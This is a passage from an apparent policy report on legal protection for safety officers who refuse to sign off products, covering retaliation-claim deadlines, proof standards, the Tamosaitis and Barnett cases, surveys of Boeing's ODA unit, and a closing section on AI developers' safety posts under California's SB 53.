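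The main federal drug law has no general ban on retaliation against drug company employees. The 2011 food safety law does protect food workers, including those who refuse to take part in a suspected violation. A quality manager who stops a shipment of breakfast cereal therefore has a federal claim that one who stops a shipment of diabetes tablets lacks. There is no good safety reason for the difference, which arose because Congress wrote whistleblower laws one industry at a time, usually after a scandal.

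State law may help, as it helped Lippman in New Jersey, but protection varies by state. Eckard used the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Her lawyers argued that GSK had caused public health programmes to pay for drugs that did not meet the required standards. The civil part of GSK's 2010 settlement was $600 million, and her share of the federal money was about $96 million.

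The reward was far more than any employment tribunal would have awarded, but she received it for exposing a fraud, not for refusing. If GSK had followed her advice and stopped the shipments at once, there would have been fewer false claims and a smaller reward, or none. A quality manager who is dismissed for blocking a bad batch has prevented the sale on which a fraud case would depend. A manager whose company sells only to private customers would have no such case either.

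### Wording that covers a refusal

A law for safety posts should protect the refusal itself. It could forbid employers to penalise post holders for withholding a release or stopping work when they honestly and reasonably doubted that it was safe or lawful to proceed. Post holders would not have to prove that the employer broke a law, and would not lose the claim just because a later test showed that the product was sound. Otherwise the law would protect only refusals that turned out to be right, which nobody can know when refusing.

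The clause should apply whether the post holder told a manager, the regulator or only the people waiting for the signature. It should expressly cover acts in the ordinary course of the job. It should also bind every company that can remove the person from the work, not only the employer, so that an operator cannot bar a contractor's inspector from a platform and disclaim responsibility.

Employers will object that this protects bad judgement. The word "reasonably" deals with part of that objection, because a QP who rejects sound batches on a whim has no reasonable doubt. To deal with the rest, the drafter can adopt the distinction in *Sinclair*. An employer could then act against a post holder whose conduct was malicious or unrelated to safety, but could not rely on the delay, expense or bad feeling that any refusal causes.

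## Bringing a claim after dismissal: deadlines, proof and results

A post holder whose refusal the law protects can still lose by filing a claim a day late or failing to prove why the employer dismissed them. Claimants may wait years for a hearing, and many settle first.

### Filing in time

Suppose an employer dismisses a post holder on 1 March, with immediate effect. The time left to file depends on the country and the industry:

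| Claim | Time limit | Last filing day |
|---|---|---|
| UK interim relief | 7 days | 8 March |
| US general workplace safety law, section 11(c) | 30 days | 31 March |
| US aviation law, 49 U.S.C. 42121 (AIR21) | 90 days | 30 May |
| UK unfair dismissal, if dismissed in March 2026 | 3 months | 31 May |
| US nuclear law, 42 U.S.C. 5851 | 180 days | 28 August |
| UK unfair dismissal, if dismissed in March 2027 | 6 months | 31 August |

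OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) lists the American filing deadlines. The aviation rules still allowed 90 days in June 2026, and seamen have 180 days. The general workplace safety law protects people who report dangers to workers, so it seldom helps someone who refused to approve a release because of a danger to passengers or patients.

The British time limit for claims doubled to six months in 2026. The longer limit applies only if the employment ended on or after 1 October, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. Before filing an ordinary claim, the employee must also try conciliation through Acas, a public body that settles workplace disputes. Conciliation can now last up to 12 weeks, according to Thompsons' *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase*, and it normally pauses the time limit.

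People can misjudge the deadline by counting from the wrong day. Under eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003), the 90-day limit in aviation starts once the employer has made the decision and told the employee. If a manager announces on 15 February that the job will end on 1 March, the last filing day is 16 May, two weeks earlier than in the table. The British limits run from the day the employment ends.

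Tribunals cannot extend the seven-day limit for interim relief. In the Employment Tribunals case *Mr Neil Harrison v FMH Conveyors International Ltd* (2026), the claimant's employment ended on 19 March 2026, so he had until 26 March to apply. He applied on 14 April, and the judge refused the application. An applicant for interim relief can skip conciliation only for the unfair dismissal claim, so the tribunal will reject any other claims on the same form if there is no conciliation certificate.

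### Protection while the claim is pending

In the UK, whistleblowers can apply for interim relief, as can employees who say their employer dismissed them for designated health and safety work. According to Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), the applicant must show a "pretty good chance" of winning at the final hearing, which is a higher standard than being more likely than not to win. The judge normally hears no witnesses. A typical hearing is held by video and lasts three hours, including an hour for the judge to read the documents and half an hour for each side to argue.

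If the application succeeds, the tribunal asks the employer to take the employee back. Most employers decline, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Interim relief*, and must then pay full salary and benefits until the case ends. They cannot recover the money even if they win. Tribunals are listing some hearings for 2030, so an order could last three years and cost an employer £240,000 in salary for someone on £80,000 a year.

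An employer with a plausible alternative reason can usually avoid such an order. Nicolas Hall was an internal auditor at the lender Paragon, a job that, like a safety post, involves finding fault with colleagues' work. Paragon dismissed him on 22 February 2024, and he applied for interim relief on 29 February, the last possible day. He said the company had punished him for disclosing accounting failures and a weakness in its computer security. Paragon said it dismissed him because his relationship with the audit managers had broken down. It said he had refused to accept the audit director's final say on reports and had disputed an appraisal that rated his performance "moderate".

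In *Hall v Paragon Finance plc* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found mistakes in how the first tribunal had treated Hall's disclosures but upheld its refusal of interim relief. Hall said nobody had raised concerns about his conduct before he blew the whistle. But Paragon cited a meeting in January 2023, shortly before his first disclosure, at which a manager had reminded him to collaborate. This evidence of earlier friction was enough to justify refusing relief at that stage. A post holder who has argued with production staff for years will often face the same problem.

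In *Duffy v BXTR 3 LTD t/a House of Gods* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed that an apparently good reason for the dismissal will usually have to be tested at the full hearing. But it sent the case back because the first tribunal had treated the mere existence of a factual dispute as decisive, as Thompsons reports. A judge must still check whether the documents undermine the employer's account.

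British tribunals used to receive perhaps 20 applications for interim relief a year. Most offices now receive about that many each month, and many show signs of being written with artificial intelligence. The tribunals' presidents say that most applications fail, but they give no success rate.

Under American aviation law, OSHA can order interim reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. The order takes effect as soon as the employer receives it, even if the employer objects. The nuclear law allows such an order only after the employee wins at a hearing. Neither law provides pay while OSHA investigates.

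### Investigation, hearing and appeal

An aviation complaint goes first to OSHA, which notifies the employer and the FAA. The employer has 20 days to submit a written defence. OSHA is supposed to issue its findings within 60 days of the filing. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. The losing side has ten business days to petition the department's review board, and can later go to a federal appeals court.

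The aviation statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, requires an "expeditious" hearing but sets no date for one. It also does not let employees take a delayed case to federal court. The nuclear statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, allows this after a year without a final decision.

Section 11(c) gives the employee even less control. If OSHA finds retaliation, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue, and the employee cannot bring the case without them.

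OSHA often misses the 60-day target. In fiscal year 2025, pending investigations under all the retaliation laws it enforces had been open for an average of 151 days, down from 187 a year earlier (OSHA). The number of staff working on retaliation complaints fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The Department of Labor has proposed leaving only section 11(c) complaints with OSHA and moving the rest, including aviation and nuclear cases, to a new Office of Civil Rights. Specialist investigators might help, but the new office would have only 38 staff to cover 24 statutes.

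### Proving why the employer acted

Suppose an inspector refuses to release an aircraft on 10 January and gives the manager a note identifying the fault and the rule it breaks. On 20 February the manager gives the inspector a poor appraisal, citing "difficult relations with the delivery team" and paperwork that was in fact late. The employer dismisses the inspector on 1 March because of the appraisal.

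Under the American aviation and nuclear laws, the inspector must show that the note was a contributing factor in the dismissal, but not that it was the main one. The seven-week gap helps, because OSHA normally treats a dismissal soon after a protected act as enough to open an investigation. The remark about the delivery team helps more, because the refusal had probably caused much of the friction.

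The US Supreme Court clarified this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* in February 2024. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders had pressed him to slant his research to suit their business. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, soon after giving him a good review, and said it was cutting staff. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that they must find "retaliatory intent".

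The Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not have to prove retaliatory intent. He had sued under a financial whistleblower law that borrows its rules of proof from AIR21, so the ruling is directly relevant to aviation. A manager who dismisses an inspector because a refusal annoyed an important customer may bear no ill will, but the refusal has still contributed to the dismissal. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely.

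Once the employee has shown that the protected act contributed to the dismissal, the employer can still win by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents employees, explains that the Labor Department asks whether the employer "would have" taken the action without the protected act. A reason that could have justified dismissal is therefore not enough. In the example, the employer has to show that it would have dismissed an inspector who had signed but whose paperwork was equally late. It will struggle to show this if two colleagues were just as late and kept their jobs, but may well succeed if it dismissed three others for late paperwork that year.

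The standard matters most in close cases. Suppose the judge thinks there was a 60% chance that the inspector would have lost the job anyway. Courts put no figure on "clear and convincing", but it requires a probability well above 50%, so the employer would lose under the aviation law. The inspector would lose on the same evidence under Section 11(c), which requires the employee to show that the dismissal would not have happened but for the protected act.

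A British tribunal would look for the principal reason for the dismissal. If the manager dismissed the employee mainly over the paperwork and the refusal only added to the irritation, the claim for automatic unfair dismissal fails. An employee with enough service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal does not carry the whole burden of proving the reason, because the employer must show what it was. But in *Kuzel v Roche Products* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal that disbelieves the employer need not accept the employee's explanation and can find a third reason.

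The inspector could still claim ordinary unfair dismissal, for instance because nobody had warned them about the paperwork. For dismissals from 1 January 2027, employees will need only six months' service to claim, and compensation will be uncapped, according to Mishcon de Reya. The old cap was at most a year's pay, so many senior people could get full compensation only by claiming for whistleblowing.

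The EU's whistleblowing directive is the most favourable to the inspector. Under Article 21(5) of Directive 2019/1937, an employee who shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment creates a presumption of retaliation. The employer must then prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Under the directive's preamble, which goes further, the employer should show that its action was not linked to the report in any way. If a national court followed that wording, the comment about the delivery team could defeat the employer's case, however late the paperwork was. But an inspector who had refused without explaining why might not have made a report, in which case the presumption would not arise.

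### How American and British claims end

The latest breakdown that OSHA publishes by statute runs from the 2018 to the 2023 fiscal year. Added up, the figures for the three laws most relevant to these posts are:

| | Aviation | Nuclear | Seamen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints accepted for investigation | 417 | 106 | 61 |
| Outcomes recorded | 484 | 159 | 61 |
| Upheld | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Settled | 81 | 43 | 10 |
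| Dismissed | 330 | 91 | 37 |
| Withdrawn | 60 | 17 | 5 |
| Moved to federal court | 0 | 6 | 7 |

OSHA upheld fewer than 3% of aviation complaints and just over 1% of nuclear ones. About 19% of aviation complainants and 28% of nuclear complainants either won or settled. Some of the recorded outcomes concern complaints from earlier years.

These rates do not measure a safety post holder's chances of success. The aviation figures cover pilots, flight attendants and mechanics as well as inspectors, and some complaints are weak. The figures also exclude the results of hearings, where judges can reverse OSHA's dismissals. But they include only complaints that passed an initial screening. In 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints across all its retaliation laws and accepted 3,352 for investigation. In a 2009 review of the programme, the congressional auditor GAO found that whistleblowers won a favourable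 outcome in a minority of cases and that OSHA's data somewhat overstated their success rate.

Aviation complaints did not increase after Congress extended AIR21 to manufacturers in December 2020. OSHA accepted 67 in the 2020 fiscal year and between 57 and 64 in each of the next three years. Nuclear complaints fell from 64 in 2013 to 13 in 2023. This drop could reflect closed plants, better management or workers who no longer thought complaining was worthwhile.

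In Britain, about a quarter of whistleblowing claims that reach a full hearing succeed. People often cite 3% as the success rate at a hearing, but England (2023), in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’*, shows that this is misleading because the figure is a percentage of all claims, including the many that settle or are withdrawn before a hearing.

### Walter Tamosaitis

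Walter Tamosaitis was the research and technology manager at the Hanford waste plant, where Donna Busche ran nuclear safety. He had worked for URS and its predecessors for more than 40 years. In 2010 he led work on whether the plant's tanks could keep radioactive waste properly mixed. Bechtel, the main contractor, would earn a fee of several million dollars if it closed the mixing issue by the end of June. At a meeting on 30 June, Tamosaitis presented a list of about 50 unresolved technical problems.

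On 1 July Bechtel's project director wrote to a URS manager, "Walt is killing us," and asked URS to move him to its corporate office that day. The manager replied that Walt would be gone the next day. On 2 July URS removed him from the project. It kept paying him but put him in a basement office with little meaningful work.

The companies denied retaliation. They cited an email Tamosaitis had sent to outside consultants on 1 July, which they considered unprofessional, and URS said it had moved him because Bechtel demanded it. The timing of the move fits the email almost as well as it fits the list of problems, so the dispute depended on what had provoked Bechtel.

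Tamosaitis complained to the Labor Department within a month. After more than a year without a final decision, he sued in federal court in November 2011, as the nuclear law allows. The trial judge ruled for the defendants without a trial. In November 2014 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling as to his direct employer, URS. It held that a jury could find that his safety concerns had contributed to his transfer, and that URS could be liable even though its customer had requested the transfer.

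The court also dismissed his claims against the Department of Energy and URS's parent company, because no complaint against them had been pending for the full year the law requires. A post holder's first complaint should therefore name every company involved. His separate claim against Bechtel in the Washington state courts failed, partly because he had kept his salary and so had no financial loss to show.

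URS dismissed him in October 2013, while the federal case was on appeal, and described the dismissal as part of a round of layoffs. In August 2015 he settled for $4.1 million. AECOM, which had bought URS by then, said that it strongly disagreed that the company had retaliated and that it had settled to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation.

The settlement came five years after his removal. In the meantime, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board investigated his concerns and reported in 2011 that managers on the project discouraged technical dissent. His case was unusually strong because two managers had put the decision in email within a day of his warning, and few post holders will find evidence like that.

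### John Barnett

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years and became a quality manager at its 787 plant in South Carolina in 2010. He reported that workers had left sharp metal slivers near flight-control wiring and that defective parts had gone missing. He believed that some of them had ended up in aircraft. In 2017 an FAA review found that the plant could not account for at least 53 such parts. Boeing denied that the problems he described had made its aircraft unsafe.

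In a quality manager's 2014 appraisal, a senior manager marked him down for reporting violations of procedure by email when he could have raised them face to face, according to a 2019 report in The New York Times, which saw the document. A quality manager who stops writing things down loses the evidence for any later claim, though a senior manager might reasonably prefer a conversation to a long chain of emails.

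Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017 and retired that March, earlier than he had planned, saying the stress had damaged his health. Boeing had not dismissed him, so he argued that its treatment had forced him out. The 90-day limit made his case harder because a complaint about the 2014 appraisal alone would have been more than two years late. He had to present the appraisal as part of a longer campaign of harassment. When retaliation is gradual, employees can miss a short deadline because each step seems too small to justify a complaint until the time for it has passed.

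OSHA took around four years to investigate, and found for Boeing. Barnett asked for a hearing, which the judge scheduled for June 2024. Unlike Tamosaitis, he could not take the case to a federal court while he waited. In March 2024 he was in Charleston giving evidence to lawyers for both sides. He died on 9 March, the day he was due to continue, aged 62 and after waiting more than seven years for a judge to hear his claim. The police later concluded that he had died by suicide.

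His family sued Boeing in March 2025, alleging that its harassment had caused his death. Boeing said it was saddened by his death and had reviewed and addressed the issues he raised several years earlier. The parties settled within about two months. Public court papers show a payment of at least $50,000 but reveal little else about the terms. No judge ruled on whether Boeing had retaliated against him.

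### What settlements conceal

OSHA counts every settlement as a positive outcome for the employee, regardless of the amount. Its statistics do not include the amount paid, whether the employee went back to work, whether the refusal had been justified or what happened to the manager. If a company had settled with three inspectors in five years, the next inspector it hired would have no easy way to find out.

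Settlement is often sensible for both sides because it gives the employee money years before an uncertain hearing might, and it lets an employer with a good defence avoid legal fees. The Labor Department must approve settlements of aviation and nuclear complaints. The NRC also forbids terms that would stop an employee from taking safety concerns to it, but the public does not learn what happened through either safeguard.

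A law could let the amount of a settlement stay confidential but require the employer to send the safety regulator the settlement, the original refusal and the outcome of the disputed release. One settlement would prove little, but several from the same plant would give the regulator a good reason to inspect that plant.

### Whether a senior post holder can go back

American law treats reinstatement as the normal remedy, and it is realistic for some people. For example, a mechanic who inspects aircraft at a large airline can return to a different shift or base, under a supervisor who had no part in the dismissal, and may have a union to help if the trouble starts again.

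Reinstatement is much less realistic for a head of safety or a company's only Qualified Person (QP). The job usually involves working every week with the executives who dismissed them, and a successor may have held it for years. Marvin Hobby, a senior manager at Georgia Power, lost his post in 1990. He won his case completely, but it took 11 years. In 2001, the Labor Department's review board ordered the company to give him a comparable position, back pay, and $250,000 for distress and damage to his reputation.

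A judge who orders reinstatement may not be able to restore the employee's power to refuse. A returning QP must be named on the manufacturer's licence again, and an ODA unit member needs the FAA's approval. The employer could also pay a full salary for a job with no real work, as URS did with Tamosaitis. A senior post holder will therefore probably receive money, and a claim for reinstatement is mainly useful for negotiating a larger settlement.

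The law should compensate for future losses whenever reinstatement is unworkable. In a small industry, a safety manager known for suing an employer may never find an equivalent job. If a 55-year-old who earned $200,000 a year can find work only at $120,000, the loss by age 65 is $800,000, before pension and interest. A law that awards only back pay to the date of judgment would leave out most of that loss. Aviation workers also need the right that nuclear workers have to go to court after a year, because delay does the employer little harm and the employee may be unable to hold out.

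## Testing whether post holders feel free to refuse

Most post holders who come under pressure never bring a claim, and many who do settle or lose. Case results are therefore weak evidence of whether an inspector feels free to leave a form unsigned. To find out, an assessor has to ask post holders and check what happened to those who refused.

### Why counts of complaints mislead

The number of reports a company receives depends on how often managers apply pressure and on how many people dare to report it. Suppose managers at one plant put pressure on inspectors 100 times a year, and the inspectors report 10% of those incidents. Managers at another plant do so 20 times, and the inspectors there report half. Both plants record ten reports. If the first plant then halves the pressure and persuades inspectors to report 40% of incidents, its count doubles to 20, and an outsider may think the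 plant has become worse.

Boeing's Speak Up hotline shows how hard a real count of reports can be to interpret. Boeing received 220% more reports through it in 2024 than in 2023, and treats the growth as a sign of trust. But the door plug blew out in the first week of 2024, and Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) says reports rose more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 from the same months of 2023. AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked whether the increase reflected a better culture or a surge of concerns after the accident. Reports kept rising in 2025, to nearly four times the 2023 level according to Boeing, so alarm over the accident probably doesn't explain all of the growth. The hotline also takes reports from the whole company, so its count is a poor guide to the much smaller ODA unit.

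A count of formal reports is more useful alongside an anonymous survey. In 2024 about 600 members of Boeing's ODA unit answered such a survey, and roughly 54 said they had experienced interference in the past year. If a regulator had received only five formal reports over the same period, it would know that most of those people had not reported the interference formally.

### The surveys of Boeing's unit members

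Few groups of safety post holders have answered as many surveys as the members of Boeing's ODA unit.

| Year | Who ran it | Who was asked | How many answered | What they were asked about, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | Unit members, number not given | More than 520 | Had experienced undue pressure: 39%. Concerned about the consequences of reporting it: 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | About 1,000 unit members | 60% | Had met interference: 40.1%. Feared retaliation: 37.1% |
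| 2021 | FAA | 32 of about 1,400 unit members, in interviews | 32 | Raised concerns about independence: 35% |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | About 1,000 unit members | 71% | Had met interference: 13.9%. Feared retaliation for reporting it: 24.1% |
| 2024 | An outside company, for Boeing | More than 900 Boeing employees in the unit | 67% | Had perceived interference directed at them in the past 12 months: 8.9% |
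| 2025 | Boeing | More than 900 employees | 62% | Interference: improved since 2022, but no percentage published |

In an early report on the 2016 survey, Bloomberg (2019), relaying The Wall Street Journal, wrote that about one in three respondents had felt potential undue pressure. The congressional committee that investigated the 737 MAX had the survey document. Its leaders, DeFazio and Larsen (2019), wrote in a letter to colleagues that 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

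The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that 80% of the members who had felt pressure had felt it more than once. That is about 31% of all respondents. In their comments, members blamed heavy workloads, the schedule and the confusion of approving work for the FAA while also serving as Boeing's technical experts.

Boeing ran this survey in November 2016, during the certification of the 737 MAX, but Congress obtained it only in 2019, from a whistleblower. At a hearing that October, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. That figure measures training, and an engineer can know how to report pressure and still expect to be punished for doing so.

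The FAA's result from 2021 rests on a much smaller group. *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* (Levin) does not give the number of people interviewed, but an FAA spokeswoman told Stars and Stripes that it was 32, from a unit that CBS News put at roughly 1,400. So the 35% represents about 11 people. Even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 52%. The interviews are better evidence of what the pressure was like. Levin quotes an employee who said design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing". One employee described a belief in the company that unit members were "supposed to be a rubber stamp".

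The fall from 40.1% in 2019 to 13.9% in 2022 is the most encouraging result in the series but also the hardest to interpret. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while the 2022 survey came from Integrity Lab, a firm founded by the Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, which developed questions with the FAA. Boeing describes the recent question as covering the past 12 months. Accounts of the 2016 and 2019 surveys mention no time limit. If there was none, someone pressured in 2014 could have answered yes.

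Sources also differ on the 2019 figure. Gates reports in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* that 44% described undue pressure that year, while Aviation Week gives 40.1% for interference. The two figures may come from different questions. Comparisons from 2022 onwards are more reliable because Boeing presents the figures of 13.9% for 2022, 12.1% for 2023 and 8.9% for 2024 as answers to the same question.

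Fear of retaliation has fallen much less, from 29% in 2016 to 24.1% in 2022, after a rise to 37.1% in 2019. In 2022 more people feared retaliation than had experienced interference, as one would expect if a few people are punished and many colleagues hear about it and become afraid. Soltes told Gates that around 20% of employees report such fear in similar surveys of large multinationals, and attributed some of Boeing's result to lingering doubt among long-serving employees. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer who had worked with the unit, called it "a terrible result".

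Dostert has the better argument. Most employees of a multinational will never have to stop a delivery, so their fear of speaking up does relatively little harm to safety. It is much more serious when a quarter of the people who approve aircraft on the regulator's behalf have that fear. Boeing's published results for 2024 cover interference and knowledge of how to report it, which had reached 99%, but they omit fear of retaliation, the measure a regulator most needs of the three.

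None of these published results shows how many members approved something they would otherwise have refused. A survey could ask, "In the past 12 months, have you signed anything that you would not have signed without pressure?" Some people would lie, since answering yes truthfully would mean admitting a breach of duty, but even a few admissions would matter more than many reports of rude emails.

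### The people who did not answer

In 2022, 29% of the members who received the survey did not reply. The published figure of 13.9% holds for everyone surveyed only if nonrespondents met interference at the same rate as respondents. The share would be 9.9% (0.71 × 13.9%) if no nonrespondents had met interference and 38.9% (9.9% + 29%) if all of them had.

Neither extreme is likely. Some people ignore every survey, and some with a grievance are especially keen to reply, but a member who fears being identified has a good reason not to reply. If non-respondents were twice as likely as respondents to have experienced interference, the true figure for 2022 would be about 18%.

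The same arithmetic gives these ranges:

| Year | Published figure | If no non-respondent had met interference | If every non-respondent had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40.1% | 24.1% | 64.1% |
| 2022 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 38.9% |
| 2024 | 8.9% | 6.0% | 39.0% |

The ranges for 2019 and 2022 overlap, so non-response could in theory account for the whole improvement. That is unlikely, because even if none of the 2019 non-respondents had faced interference, about half of the 2022 non-respondents would need to have faced it for the true rate to be unchanged. Some of the fall is therefore probably real, unless the change in the question caused it.

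The evidence of further improvement between 2022 and 2024 is weaker. The published figure fell by five points, but the upper limit did not move because more people did not respond. The response rate fell again in 2025, to 62%. These rates are still high compared with those of company surveys, which Soltes puts at 30% to 40%. But an assessor should ask who has stopped answering and whether they work in the same place.

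An anonymous survey can still reveal who answered it. Aviation Week found that the 26 questions in the 2022 survey included the respondent's location, job function and time spent on FAA work. Those details help a company find the department with a bad manager, but they can also identify the only structures specialist at a small site. The outside firm should keep the individual answers to itself and give the company no results for groups of fewer than about ten people.

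### Nuclear, offshore and medicines

These surveys try to measure what nuclear regulators call a "safety-conscious work environment", the opposite of a chilled one. The assessments at the Hanford waste plant show how much the result can depend on the method.

In 2010, after URS had removed Walter Tamosaitis from the project, the Department of Energy's oversight office interviewed staff. It reported that most felt comfortable raising safety concerns, though some feared retaliation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board investigated in 2011, drawing on witnesses and many documents, and was much more critical. The department's oversight office returned with outside specialists, who combined a survey with interviews and group discussions. It also found employees unwilling to challenge management decisions openly, and published those findings in January 2012.

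Conditions may have worsened between the first assessment and the last. The 2010 result could also mislead any assessor, because most people can feel free to object while the few whose job is to object do not. Thousands of people worked on the plant, and only a small number could have held up a payment by refusing to close a technical issue. An average across the workforce would barely reflect the fear of that small group. An assessor should therefore report post holders' answers separately.

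The NRC has sometimes required outside assessments. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the reactor's lid. When the NRC let the plant restart in 2004, it ordered the owner to pay for outside assessments every year for five years, including assessments of the plant's safety culture. Five years of assessments can reveal whether a company's behavior gets worse once the regulator's attention moves elsewhere.

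The offshore surveys described earlier are harder to compare because they covered different things. Transocean's survey covered other people's fear of reprisals, while Unite asked North Sea workers whether fear had ever stopped them personally from reporting an incident. Many workers can answer yes to the first question because of the same frightened colleague, and a worker can answer yes to the second because of one bad month in a 30-year career. Norway's offshore regulator has a better survey because it can compare answers over time. It has sent offshore workers a questionnaire every two years since 2001, including on whether production comes before safety in practice.

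The survey of European QPs does not separate pressure from professional judgement, because a QP who would sign may do so out of fear or because they believe patients need the medicine. It would be more useful to ask QPs whether anyone responsible for production or sales had asked them to reconsider a refusal in the past year, and what happened next.

### Checks an assessor can run

Surveys record perceptions, so an assessor also needs evidence of what the company did. An employer that knows any of these checks is coming can game it.

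| Check | Warning sign | How an employer can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | None in hundreds of decisions | Ask informally whether the post holder will sign, and submit only what will pass |
| Share of refusals overridden | Many, especially by the same second signatory | Record the second signature as a new release |
| Time to resolution | Long waits, or reversals within minutes | Close the case and open another |
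| Pay and turnover after refusing | Smaller raises, or earlier departures | Delay the punishment, or record a forced departure as voluntary |
| Interviews by outsiders | Similar accounts of pressure from people who do not work together | Choose the interviewees, or brief them |

A low number of refusals can mean that production is excellent, so the assessor needs to compare it with the rate at similar plants. If QPs at those plants refuse 2% of batches, a QP who has handled 200 equally good batches would have less than a 2% chance of never refusing one. A record of no refusals would not prove pressure, but it would justify picking 20 of the releases at random and asking an outside expert whether they should have gone ahead. The count of refusals should include anything that production withdrew after the post holder raised a doubt. Otherwise most refusals will go unrecorded, because production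 staff will ask the post holder informally before requesting a formal decision.

To find overrides, the assessor should list every batch or aircraft that one person declined to release and another released within, say, 30 days, whatever the company called the second decision. An override rate of zero isn't necessarily good, because post holders may refuse only when they are certain that nobody will oppose them.

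The assessor should examine the longest and shortest times to resolution as well as the average. An average of four days can hide one refusal that management left open for five months while the post holder's colleagues lost their bonuses. If an inspector refuses at 4.10 and signs at 4.25, the assessor should ask what changed in between and whether anyone repaired anything.

Pay and turnover figures are the hardest to fake completely, but they usually cover few people. Suppose 20 post holders at a company refused something last year, and about 10% of similar staff leave each year. Two departures would be normal, and there is roughly a 13% chance of at least four even if refusing made no difference. Among 200 post holders, 40 departures where 20 were expected would be very hard to put down to luck. A regulator should therefore pool the data across companies. It should also follow people for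 at least three years, because a manager can wait until a 12-month comparison ends before retaliating.

The test should also count resignations. In the dispute over two Boeing engineers' appraisals, SPEEA says one of the engineers "left in disgust". A personnel database could record that departure the same way as a move to a better job.

Interviews can provide explanations that the figures cannot, if the employer does not control the interviews. Boeing's lawyers briefed some of the people who spoke to the expert panel on the company before they did so. The assessor should draw names at random from the full list of post holders, then add former post holders and anyone whom critics suggest. The House committee reported that one critic, Ed Pierson, gave the FAA a list of people to interview. Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, had warned executives about schedule pressure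 before the crashes. Six months after the FAA met Pierson, the person at the top of the list had still not heard from the agency, according to Pierson.

Questions about events work better than questions about feelings. Post holders who are asked "Do you feel able to refuse?" may say yes out of loyalty. Asking "When did you last refuse, who contacted you afterwards, and what did they want?" produces an account that the assessor can check against emails and release records.

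### The limits of the evidence

Most of what is known about these protections comes from failures. Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon had public inquiries because people died, and the Hanford dispute led to Senate testimony because URS dismissed someone. When a QP refuses a contaminated batch and the manager accepts the decision, nobody holds an inquiry. The published cases can therefore show how a protection fails, but not how often it works. A regulator could begin to estimate that by collecting a random sample of refusals each year, including the ones that caused no trouble.

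Comparisons before and after a reform can also mislead, because other conditions change at the same time. Between 2019 and 2022, Boeing reorganised its ODA unit and Congress banned interference. But Gates reports that experienced engineers left during the pandemic, and some of those who had suffered the most pressure may have been among them. The FAA was also blocking 787 deliveries when unit members answered the survey in May 2022, so managers had less reason to hurry inspectors working on those aircraft.

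The 2024 survey also went to unit members who work for Boeing's suppliers, which gives a rough comparison group. The share of this group that perceived interference fell from 3.4% in 2023 to zero, while the share among Boeing's own employees fell by 3.2 points. If the comparison is fair, Boeing's internal changes did nothing to reduce perceived interference that year. It may not be fair, because the supplier group could be small enough for one or two answers to move the figure, and Boeing's reforms may have helped its members too. But the comparison is a reason not to credit the new reporting lines with the whole improvement.

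A harder test of Boeing's protections is now under way, as the company tries to build more aircraft and the FAA gives it back some authority to certify them. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*. If interference stays low while production rises, the case that these protections work will be much stronger than it was in 2022.

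A regulator planning a new protection can get better evidence by introducing it in stages. It could pick half of the eligible sites at random, apply the rule there for a year, and run the same survey at all eligible sites before and after. If the rule works, staff at the other sites would have gone a year without useful protection. But the regulator would learn whether it works before making it permanent everywhere.

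## Applying the steps to safety officers at AI developers

As of December 2026, no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union gives anyone at an AI developer the power to stop a model's training or release by refusing to approve it. These laws do protect some employees who report dangers. Developers have created safety posts and review groups voluntarily and are free to change or abolish them. A safety officer at an AI developer may therefore do much the same work as a Qualified Person (QP) or an ODA unit member, but the law does not require the officer's signature.

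### The laws and the bills

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law protects some employees who report such risks, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened other safeguards.

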